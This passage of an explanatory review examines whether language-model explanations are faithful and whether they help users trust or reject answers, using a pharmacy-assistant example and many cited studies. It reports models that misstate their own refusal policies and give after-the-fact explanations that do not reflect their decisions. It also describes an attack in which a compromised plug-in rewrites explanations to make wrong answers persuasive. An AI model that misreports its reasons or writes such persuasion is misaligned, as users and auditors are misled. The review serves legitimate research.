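Some of the gap came from calculation errors, because a model can fill in a checklist correctly and still add it up wrongly. The gap largely disappeared when the models passed the checklist to an external program that computed the decision. Stronger instructions to follow the checklist helped only a little. An operator who wants the recorded entries to determine the outcome should therefore let a program compute it, as a symbolic engine does. Somov and colleagues used older models with reasoning switched off, so newer ones may follow edits better.

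### When two rules would each be enough

The deletion test can mislead if more than one rule permits the same reply. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) demonstrates this with planted rules, so the true cause is known. The paper examines models that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Under one rule, the model had to classify any clinical note containing the word "saffron" as an emergency. Other rules applied when a note contained any one of several code words, or two together.

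The paper then tested attribution methods, which estimate how much each input word influenced the result. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time. LIME and KernelSHAP delete many combinations of words and estimate each word's contribution from the results. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were real triggers when the model had followed the rule.

| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
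|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Two together | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Leave-one-out fails on "either" rules because the remaining word is enough to trigger the rule. The probability hardly moves, and both words look unimportant.

These scores describe attribution methods, so they don't indicate how often a written rationale names the right rule. But deleting a rule to test its influence can mislead in the same way. Suppose the pharmacy adds a rule D that allows doses printed on the packet, and a customer asks about a dose that appears on both the packet and the leaflet. Deleting rule B alone changes nothing because rule D still permits the reply, so a hasty auditor would conclude that rule B had no influence.

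Four runs can expose the overlap. Let $v$ be the share of replies that give the dose when the named rules are present, with the rest of the policy unchanged. The auditor computes

$$v(B, D) - v(B) - v(D) + v(\text{neither}).$$

With shares of 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.03, the result is −0.90. A negative result means either rule alone is enough, and a positive result means the reply needs both. The check gave the right sign in 98% to 100% of cases when the paper applied it to pairs of known code words.

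Knowing how rules combine also helped some models predict decisions. Four other models tried to predict one small model's choices on new notes. Adding the signs of these interactions to the explanation raised accuracy from about 80% to over 96% for two of them, but the other two improved little or not at all. A list of influential words did not show whether either word was enough alone or both were needed, and a rationale that only names two rules has the same limitation.

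A correct citation is also weak evidence that the rule caused the decision, because models are good at finding a fitting rule afterwards. In Arunkumar V's experiments, 20 models explained refusals that an outside program had made. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations still named a rule or missing permission that had caused the refusal.

### Rules that models state for themselves

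A business might ask a model to state its rules instead of writing rules for it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared such statements with behaviour. Four models described their policy on 45 categories of harm, including when they would refuse and whether a fictional or professional setting would matter. Each description was then classified by type, such as an absolute refusal or a refusal with stated exceptions. The models next received test requests in new conversations that did not include these statements. The consistency score is the share of scorable replies that matched the stated rule.

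| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.800 |

In most violations, a model had claimed it would always refuse and then complied. o4-mini, the only reasoning model, was the most consistent, but in 13 categories it gave no policy clear enough to test. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories.

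The scores depend heavily on the test set. For each model, 9,000 of the 9,450 clearly harmful prompts were reworded versions of the other 450. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones, so a more ordinary mix of requests would probably give higher consistency. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes it as external to them.

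Even with these reservations, a model's statement that it never does something is poor evidence that it won't. An operator's written policy gives auditors a fixed standard to compare replies with, because its text doesn't change with the model's descriptions of itself.

### Improving the reasons without training

One way to make reasons more faithful is to measure what influenced a decision and steer the explanation towards it. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) does this without training. After the model has decided, an attribution method scores each input token by its influence on the decision. While the model writes its explanation, the software adjusts its attention so that the explanation draws more on the high-scoring tokens. If "I'm 16" had affected the pharmacy assistant's reply, the explanation would become more likely to mention the customer's age.

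Alon and colleagues first used altered inputs to show that ordinary explanations often don't reflect the evidence behind a decision. Their method improved faithfulness significantly across several models, benchmarks and prompts. It needs access to the model's attention, which most commercial services don't provide. It also depends on accurate attribution, and the planted rules show that some attribution methods miss a cause when another would have been enough to decide the case.

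*Drift* (Li, Yan and He, 2025) uses rewards to guide a model's text as it is generated, without training that model. A separately trained classifier first chooses the label, such as a mark for a student's answer, and the software blocks every other label. The main model then writes several candidate explanations. A second model, trained on material from the same field, scores them token by token, and the software selects the one with the highest average score.

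With Llama-3-8B as the main model, average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 42% to 74%, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.050 to 0.112, which is still low. For student answers, the score measures whether the explanation changes when the researchers delete a relevant clause. For the other tasks, it is the share of explanations that mention a newly inserted word, which rose from 9% to 19% on one task. Each dataset supplied only 100 test cases.

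Those scores measure sensitivity to the input, not whether the explanation reports what caused the decision. In Drift, the classifier selects the label and a different model explains it, so the explanation can become more accurate about the student's answer without describing anything the classifier did. A pharmacy might accept this if it wanted a better justification, but it shouldn't present the text as an account of how the decision was made.

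*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds counterfactual checks to a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. These checks examine how a decision and its explanation respond when the evidence changes. The system's faithfulness score when critical evidence was removed was 0.76, up from 0.57 with document retrieval alone. A bank could use such checks to catch citations that don't affect the decision.

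Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. Their removal wrapper first gets an answer and an explanation from the model. A second language model lists the pieces of information in the input and deletes those that the explanation didn't credit. The original model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. If the second model has deleted everything it should, uncredited information can no longer affect the answer.

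The test of the wrapper used questions where a hint had changed the answer. One measure is the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it as a reason, where 1 would be a perfect score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.274 | 0.335 |
| Instruction to ignore the user's opinion | 0.475 | 0.574 |
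| Removal wrapper | 0.873 | 0.924 |

The wrapper did much better than the instruction. It also scored 100% on mentioning the hint, but only because it deletes every hint that the explanation leaves out. A third measure tests whether an explanation helps another model predict answers to related questions. For Gemma-4-12B, ordinary explanations made the predictions worse, with a score of −0.190. The wrapper raised the score to 0.125, although the uncertainty range still reached zero.

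Luo and colleagues designed the wrapper for information that shouldn't influence a decision, such as a job candidate's gender. But an explanation may also omit information that should influence it. When the 16-year-old asks for the leaflet dose, the assistant's reason mentions the leaflet but not the user's age. The wrapper would delete the age and resubmit the question, so the assistant would lack the information it needs to apply rule C. The new explanation would describe the new decision more completely, but the reply would still omit the pharmacist. An operator could reduce this risk by protecting any fact that the rules mention, so that the wrapper could correct a customer's spelling but couldn't remove their age.

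## Do explanations raise users' trust?

A pharmacy can test whether a rule influenced a model's decision by deleting the rule and rerunning the case. Its customers see only the stated reason, which may affect their trust whether or not it reflects how the model decided. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, mainly of AI that doesn't generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. It also doesn't prove that explanations raise trust, since people who already like a system may find it both clearer and more trustworthy.

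### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude, so researchers often measure it with a questionnaire. A typical item is "I trust this assistant", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight science and maths problems, then used a similar item to ask about trust in the AI system's outputs in general.

Other researchers record behaviour, such as how often people accept an AI's answer. Another behavioural measure, weight of advice, records how far people move their own estimate towards the AI's:

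$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

Suppose a customer guesses that a painkiller takes 60 minutes to work. The assistant says 20, and the customer settles on 30. The weight is (30 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that behaviour measures reliance and that researchers shouldn't call it trust. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter. A customer who doubts the assistant may still follow its advice at midnight because the pharmacy is closed, and one who trusts it may phone a pharmacist anyway because the patient is a baby. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs record what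 users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that showing detailed evidence lowered users' trust in a model without clearly changing how much they relied on it. Their interface breaks a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. They asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to improve a draft written by a language model, once with this interface and once with a simpler one. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with the detailed one. Reliance, measured by how much of the draft people left unedited, was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with the detailed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

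Time pressure probably contributed. The guideline was 20 minutes per task, and new questions took about 90 seconds to answer. One participant doubted some of the output but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". The two measures also covered different things, since the questionnaire was about the model that answered questions and the editing score was about a draft prepared beforehand.

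### Correct plans and explained plans

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues compared how correctness and explanations affect trust. Thirty people recruited online judged two plans from each of four planners for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers has to carry balls to particular rooms. One planner was a symbolic program that searches for a shortest solution, and all its plans were correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half their plans were correct.

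Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after reading each plan, and again after receiving more information. For the symbolic program and the plain language model, that information was only a verdict on whether the plan was correct. Another version of the language model added an explanation to the verdict, for example that the robot had failed to move a certain ball.

Adding explanations to the language model made no significant difference to trust, either before or after the verdict. Average trust in the symbolic program rose from 5.68 before the verdict to 6.27 afterwards, while average trust in the plain language model fell from 3.97 to 3.85.

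This is good evidence that correctness matters when people can follow a plan and find its mistakes, but weaker evidence that explanations don't matter. People in both language-model conditions learned whether the plan had worked, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a reason to that verdict. For correct plans, the explanation only stated that the plan met its goal, which adds almost nothing. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand and made them truthful, whereas a model's own explanation might justify a bad plan.

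The study was also small, so it could have missed a half-point effect from explanations. The fourth planner let people choose a step from which the language model would rewrite its plan. Trust in it reached 4.45 after the revision, 0.60 above the plain version, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often people correctly accepted or rejected a plan. People averaged 1.76 out of 2 with explanations and 1.52 with the plain language model. But in the explained condition they decided after the verdict had given them the answer, while in the plain condition they decided before the verdict.

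### Notes about an answer's sources

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied explanations of where an answer came from. Their system finds relevant documents and writes a short answer from them. For each of 30 questions, they prepared a good answer and a worse one, which covered less of the topic or came from the model's memory instead of documents. Participants rated on a five-point scale which answer they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with one type of explanation added and rated them again.

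| Explanation | Added to the good answer | Added to the worse answer | Switches to the good answer, per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A list of supporting passages | A note that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Grounding | Links from each statement to a passage | A note that readers can't reliably check its claims | 27 |
| Coverage | A note that it covers several aspects | A note that it covers one aspect, with a missing topic named | 19 |

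People trusted the good answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The switches in the table account for 69 of the 81 extra choices, so the rest must have come from people who had trusted both equally. Even with explanations, people did not prefer the good answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments suggest this was because they often favoured answers that were clearer or gave more practical advice. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best.

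Grounding changed the most choices, although the paper's introduction ranks sources first. The difference between 27 and 19 is small enough to be due to chance, and it could also reflect the questions, which differed for each type of explanation. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so a few people's habits could have shaped the ranking.

The question "Which response do you trust more?" also doesn't measure whether trust went up. A warning that one answer has no traceable origin could produce all these switches by lowering trust in that answer, without changing trust in the other. This would still be useful for a pharmacy, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say that explanations build trust.

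### Plans that follow the player's strategy

Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, had 18 people play Risk, a board game about conquering territory, with an AI planner. Players typed their strategies in ordinary language. A language model turned each strategy into pairs of an intention, such as strengthening a border, and a constraint, such as placing five troops on a given territory. Software then ruled out moves that broke the constraints.

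Each player used the system in three modes: following the player's strategy, ignoring it and simply trying to win, and deliberately working against it. Players rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. Trust was much higher when the system followed their strategy, by 1.76 standard deviations compared with ignoring it and 1.51 compared with opposing it. Trust didn't differ significantly between the other two modes.

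The study shows that whether the plan followed the player's wishes affected trust, since that is what differed between modes. Alrashedy and colleagues present the result as evidence that showing intentions and constraints improves trust, but their comparison doesn't support that. To measure the effect of explanation, they would have needed to give players the same plans with and without the pairs.

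In the Risk game, the person rating the system had also given it its instructions, but the pharmacy's assistant follows rules set by the pharmacy. When rule A leads the assistant to withhold a dose, it goes against what the customer asked for, so the Risk result gives no reason to expect that customer's trust to rise.

### Explanations seen alone and side by side

An early experiment with language models suggested that the way people see explanations can matter as much as their content. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma, Siu and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the suggestions in 11 styles. Some had no explanation, some had an ordinary one, and some had one that the model was told to make false.

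When people rated each response on its own, trust didn't differ significantly between the response styles and averaged close to 4 out of 5. But when people ranked several responses by trustworthiness, they placed ordinary explanations above deliberately false ones, and both above a response that only stated that the model had thought carefully. Users normally see one response at a time, with nothing to compare it to, so the individual ratings are closer to real use.

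The ranking result has two weaknesses. The response without reasons boasted about careful thought, which some participants said made it less trustworthy, so the responses with explanations may have ranked higher partly because people disliked the boast. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected how the model had reached its suggestion, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. If it is, participants were comparing deliberately false explanations with ones that might have been unfaithful by accident.

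Later work found that explanations can have an effect even when people see one answer at a time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, with an AI's help. An explanation raised agreement with the AI from 67.2% to 78.2% when the AI was right, and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. People's confidence in their final answers also rose, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when the AI was right, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2%.

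Even text that gives no reasons can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Some saw a "thinking" message for five seconds before the advice. The messages stated the chatbot's aims, such as relying on psychological research, but gave no reasons for the advice. When the messages were about expertise, as in this example, people described the chatbot as trustworthy and competent. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice whether or not a message appeared.

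### Why the results differ

The experiments compared explanations with different things, which makes some of their results less contradictory than they look.

| Study | People | The explained version was compared with | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | The same planner with only a verdict | No significant change in trust |
| Łajewska and Balog | 21 | The same pair of answers with no notes | More people trusted the better answer |
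| Sharma and colleagues | 99 | Suggestions without reasons | None when seen alone, higher in rankings |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 308 | A one-sentence answer | More agreement |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 | A simpler interface | Less trust, no significant change in reliance |

An explanation makes more difference when the answer would otherwise be a single sentence. In the experiment with 308 people, 28 wrote that they rejected the AI's answer because it had no explanation. Current assistants usually explain their answers without being asked, so a business that adds another sentence citing a rule should expect a smaller effect.

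The share of correct answers matters as well, because an explanation can expose a mistake. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $u$ the average change in trust from explaining a right answer, and $w$ the change from explaining a wrong one. The overall change is

$$a\,u + (1-a)\,w.$$

If a good explanation raises trust by half a point when the answer is right and lowers it by half a point when the answer is wrong, average trust depends on how many answers are right. When half are right, as in the planner study, the average stays the same even though trust in individual answers changes. When 90% are right, the average rises by 0.4 points. In the experiment with 308 people, however, ChatGPT had written an argument for whichever answer the researchers specified, and agreement rose whether that answer was right or wrong.

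The task also affects what an explanation can do. A plan for moving balls either works or fails, and a patient reader can find any faulty step. A headline has no correct answer, so a false account of why the model chose it may not make the headline any worse for the person using it.

Small samples explain some of the disagreement too. The correlation of 0.2 that Atf and Lewis found corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups. An experiment with separate groups would need about 95 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing both versions to the same people might halve that number, but it would still be more than the 30 in the planner study. A study that size could find "no significant difference" even if the effect were as large as the one in the combined research.

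Finally, people can trust an answer more just because it looks checkable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Ratings were higher when answers had citations, even random ones taken from other people's questions, and one citation raised ratings as much as five did. People hovered over a citation to see its address for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Those who did gave lower ratings, perhaps because they saw that a source was irrelevant or because they were already suspicious. A pharmacy customer may likewise trust a dose more because the assistant mentions the official leaflet, even without opening it.

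## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

If a mention of the official leaflet leads a customer to trust a dose, the mention helps if the dose is right and does harm if the dose is wrong. Average trust rises in both cases, so researchers who study appropriate reliance record what people do with right and wrong answers separately.

### Four measures

Suppose customers judge 100 answers from the pharmacy's assistant, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. They accept 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

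| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Overall accuracy (right answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 81 + 4 of 100 | 85% |
| False trust (share of accepted answers that are wrong) | 6 of 87 | 6.9% |

Any one of these numbers can mislead on its own. Customers who accepted everything would have an accuracy of 90%, which beats the 85% here, but they would catch no mistakes. Customers who rejected almost everything could have very low false trust and still miss most of the good advice. A better sign that an explanation helps people judge is a wider gap between the two acceptance rates. Let $r$ be the acceptance of right answers and $w$ the acceptance of wrong ones. If half the answers are right,

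$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r-w).$$

People who accept right and wrong answers equally often therefore judge correctly half the time, however trusting they are.

Before today's chatbots, Gagan Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was correct, as Palod and colleagues recount. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and others found that showing an AI's confidence scores brought people's trust closer to its reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. Much of this research studied systems that highlighted important words or features, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

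### Exam problems that people couldn't check

Palod and colleagues tested such arguments in May 2026 on high-school graduates recruited online, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most didn't know enough to solve the problems, so they had little chance of checking the answers. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and decided whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a $0.25 bonus.

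Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either a one-sided explanation arguing for the answer, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer. Commercial services usually show something like the summary.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
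|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

For the one-sided explanation, the 25 people made 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. They accepted right answers 74 times and wrong ones 58 times, so false trust, the share of acceptances that went to wrong answers, was 58/132, or 43.9%.

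Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance regardless of correctness, and that only two-sided arguments help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This table shows better results for ordinary explanations. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. The summary, like the two-sided arguments, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

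Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They suggest that these people lacked the knowledge to judge an answer on its own. If so, every type of explanation helped people judge the answer.

These differences are all small in absolute terms. The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups are consistent with 24 people in each group instead of 25, which makes 192 judgments per group. Each group accepted 110 answers. In the answer-only group, 58 of those were right and 52 were wrong, compared with 65 right and 45 wrong in the two-sided group. So the benefit of two-sided arguments was seven more right answers accepted and seven fewer wrong ones.

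An appendix compares the two-sided group with each of the others on accuracy and on both acceptance rates, and two of the 12 tests were significant. People who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% range from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better. The paper reports no direct test of the trace, the summary or the one-sided explanation against the answer alone, so its main claim about them is untested.

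The answer-only group may also have scored low by chance. It judged 46.7% of the answers correctly on problems that people said they couldn't solve, and 47.4% on problems they might have solved with more time. Guessing would have given about 50%. An unusually low baseline would make all four kinds of explanation look more helpful than they are.

The pattern was different when people said they knew the answer immediately. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation but only 61.5% with arguments on both sides. That drop may be based on very few cases, since 8 correct judgments out of 13 would give 61.5%. But it makes sense that someone who can check an answer needs an explanation less, as Fok and Weld argue, and reading a list of possible errors might even lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

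### What people found helpful

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model, R1, reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of R1's own traces. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after being given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. People therefore gave the highest ratings to explanations that reported none of R1's reasoning.

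People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% of the time, against 66.7%). They may have taken a long, confused trace as a sign that the answer was unreliable. If so, a business that tidies up its model's reasoning before showing it to customers may remove a useful warning. This is only a guess, because people decided for themselves which traces were helpful, and harder problems may have produced both worse traces and worse answers.

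### How often the assistant is right

Half the answers in the exam study were wrong, and few pharmacies would use an assistant with that error rate. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, their accuracy would be 59% with the answer alone, 66% with arguments on both sides and 72% with the trace. All three are below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. The trace and the two-sided arguments tied in the study, but the trace would now be ahead because it led people to accept more right answers.

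People who learned that an assistant was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, so these figures aren't forecasts. They do show that the choice of explanation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pharmacy might prefer the two-sided arguments if a wrong dose could kill someone, even though customers would reject more good advice. If the worst outcome is an unnecessary phone call, it might prefer whichever explanation makes people accept right answers.

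### Contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and contradictions within an explanation also affected reliance. When people noticed a contradiction, they relied less on wrong answers. In the pharmacy, for example, a reply might give the leaflet's limit as four tablets a day and then recommend two tablets every four hours. A customer could spot this without opening the leaflet. But a consistent argument for a wrong dose would contain no contradiction to notice.

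Clickable sources worked better than explanations, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust, but their participants rarely looked at where a citation led. A source can help people reject a wrong answer only if it is real and relevant and they look at it. A missing source can also help if it makes them suspicious. A pharmacy could make checking easier by quoting the exact sentence from the leaflet beside the dose and linking to the page.

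### Missing steps in moral reasoning

A reader may also accept a right answer for a bad reason. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in reasoning. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture, a short text and a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound. The researchers edited the others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or invent a detail. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and then said, in this order, whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

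| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people missed the omissions. Some of the 39.4% who reported one were probably guessing, since 15.5% also reported an error where there was none. The question told people to look for errors, so customers just reading a reply might notice even fewer omissions. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six current models, and that models used as checkers missed omissions more often than other errors.

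The pharmacy assistant's reply to the 16-year-old, "I can give this dose because it appears in the official leaflet", is wrong because it leaves out the user's age. It contains no contradictions or invented facts, and people seem to be worst at noticing omissions.

The wording of explanations also affected whether people reported errors. Phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that" lowered the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in a neutrally worded explanation, about 38% would report it in a confidently worded one. Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust, so a company that tracked only satisfaction ratings would not see the harm.

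Park and colleagues conclude that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), although asking about them back to back may have strengthened the link. But trust also fell by about a full point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made-up information. Even a missing step lowered it by 0.37, a significant drop, though the paper's text describes trust as largely unchanged. People who reported errors tended to trust the model less, as careful readers should, so the problem was mainly that people failed to notice errors.

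The main results combine right and wrong verdicts, so they measure whether people detect bad reasoning, not whether they reject wrong verdicts. Moral questions are also an unusually hard test, because people disagree about the right verdict and have few ways to check it.

### Explanations written to mislead

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations deliberately written to make wrong answers sound convincing, unlike those in the exam study. It considers an attacker who can't change a model's answer but can rewrite its explanation, for example through a compromised plug-in.

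Each of 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the explanations in assigned styles, and the researchers discarded those that another model rated least trustworthy, along with some with obvious fabrications. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that trust on.

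Explanations written to persuade gave readers almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. People relied on the explanation for about 65% of their ratings, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those ratings, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who relied on what they already knew did much better, with averages of 5.76 and 4.47. People also trusted wrong answers to easy questions 1.05 points less than wrong answers to hard ones.

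Citations and statistics earned more trust than other kinds of evidence in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually earned more than flattery or sympathy. The exact ranking of styles is less reliable, because some would come out near the top by luck. The design allows 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, so each would have received only about 49 ratings of wrong answers if the questions were spread evenly.

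Fan and colleagues measured trust ratings, not decisions to accept or reject an answer. Every participant saw an explanation with every answer, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added. The findings matter for the pharmacy because a calm sentence citing an official leaflet is close to the most persuasive style they found. That is good if the leaflet does contain the dose, but customers will probably believe a false citation too.

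### A study in which explanations improved accuracy

The most favourable result comes from a task in which people had to work out the answer themselves. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how far one member of an online community trusts another, based on a network of known ratings. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions with and without the models' explanations. They were 28.97% more accurate and 24.73% more confident with the explanations.

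The figure of 28.97 is presumably a relative increase, such as a rise from 50% to 64.5%. It can't be a difference in percentage points, because the 20 volunteers gave 240 answers under each condition, and no two scores out of 240 differ by exactly that amount. A relative increase of that size would still be a large improvement, larger than any in the exam study.

However, several features of the design favour explanations. The volunteers knew nothing about the subject beforehand, so the reasoning may have taught them how to approach the questions. They also saw every question twice, and a second attempt can be better than the first without any help. Most importantly, the researchers hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so the volunteers never had to decide whether to accept it. The study doesn't report how they did when the reasoning pointed to the wrong conclusion,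 which is the case that matters for false trust.

It does suggest a different use for explanations. A pharmacy could show a trainee the relevant rules and facts without the assistant's conclusion, so the trainee would have to follow the reasoning to reach an answer instead of simply approving one. This would be too slow for most customers, but it might suit staff who review disputed replies.

### How two-sided arguments might work

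Making people suspicious of every answer is an easy way to get them to accept fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite work by Jessica Bo and others in which measures against overreliance on language models reduced it but failed to improve appropriate reliance. Two-sided arguments are promising because they seem to have led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

A model wrote these arguments after receiving the problem and the answer, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. It wasn't told whether the answer was right. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, none of which is in the actual solution. For a wrong answer, the case against might identify the real error, so whether the objections are specific or only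 hypothetical could help a reader judge the answer. Palod and colleagues didn't test whether people used the arguments in this way.

For the reply to the 16-year-old, a two-sided explanation might read: "The leaflet gives this dose, and rule B allows me to repeat it. However, you said you are 16, and I haven't told you to ask a pharmacist." This would expose an omission, and readers rarely notice omissions. But the model would first have to detect it, and may miss the same fact twice, as with self-revision. If it finds nothing specific, it may produce a generic warning that makes customers doubt a sound answer.

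### Rules that users can edit

Letting people change a system's rules is another way to help them judge it. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 43 people and three prediction tasks: a person's income, a house's price and whether a patient has heart disease. The AI was a small neural network, and the interface showed its behaviour as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. One group could only read the tree. A second could rewrite it, and the software turned the new rules into an equivalent network. A third could also ask the AI to improve the rules they had written.

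The researchers then asked people to predict what the AI would decide in new cases. The first three rows below show how often people predicted correctly when they could see the rules. The last two show the AI's own accuracy.

| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's predictions, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| People's predictions, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
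| People's predictions, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the data behind the users' guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

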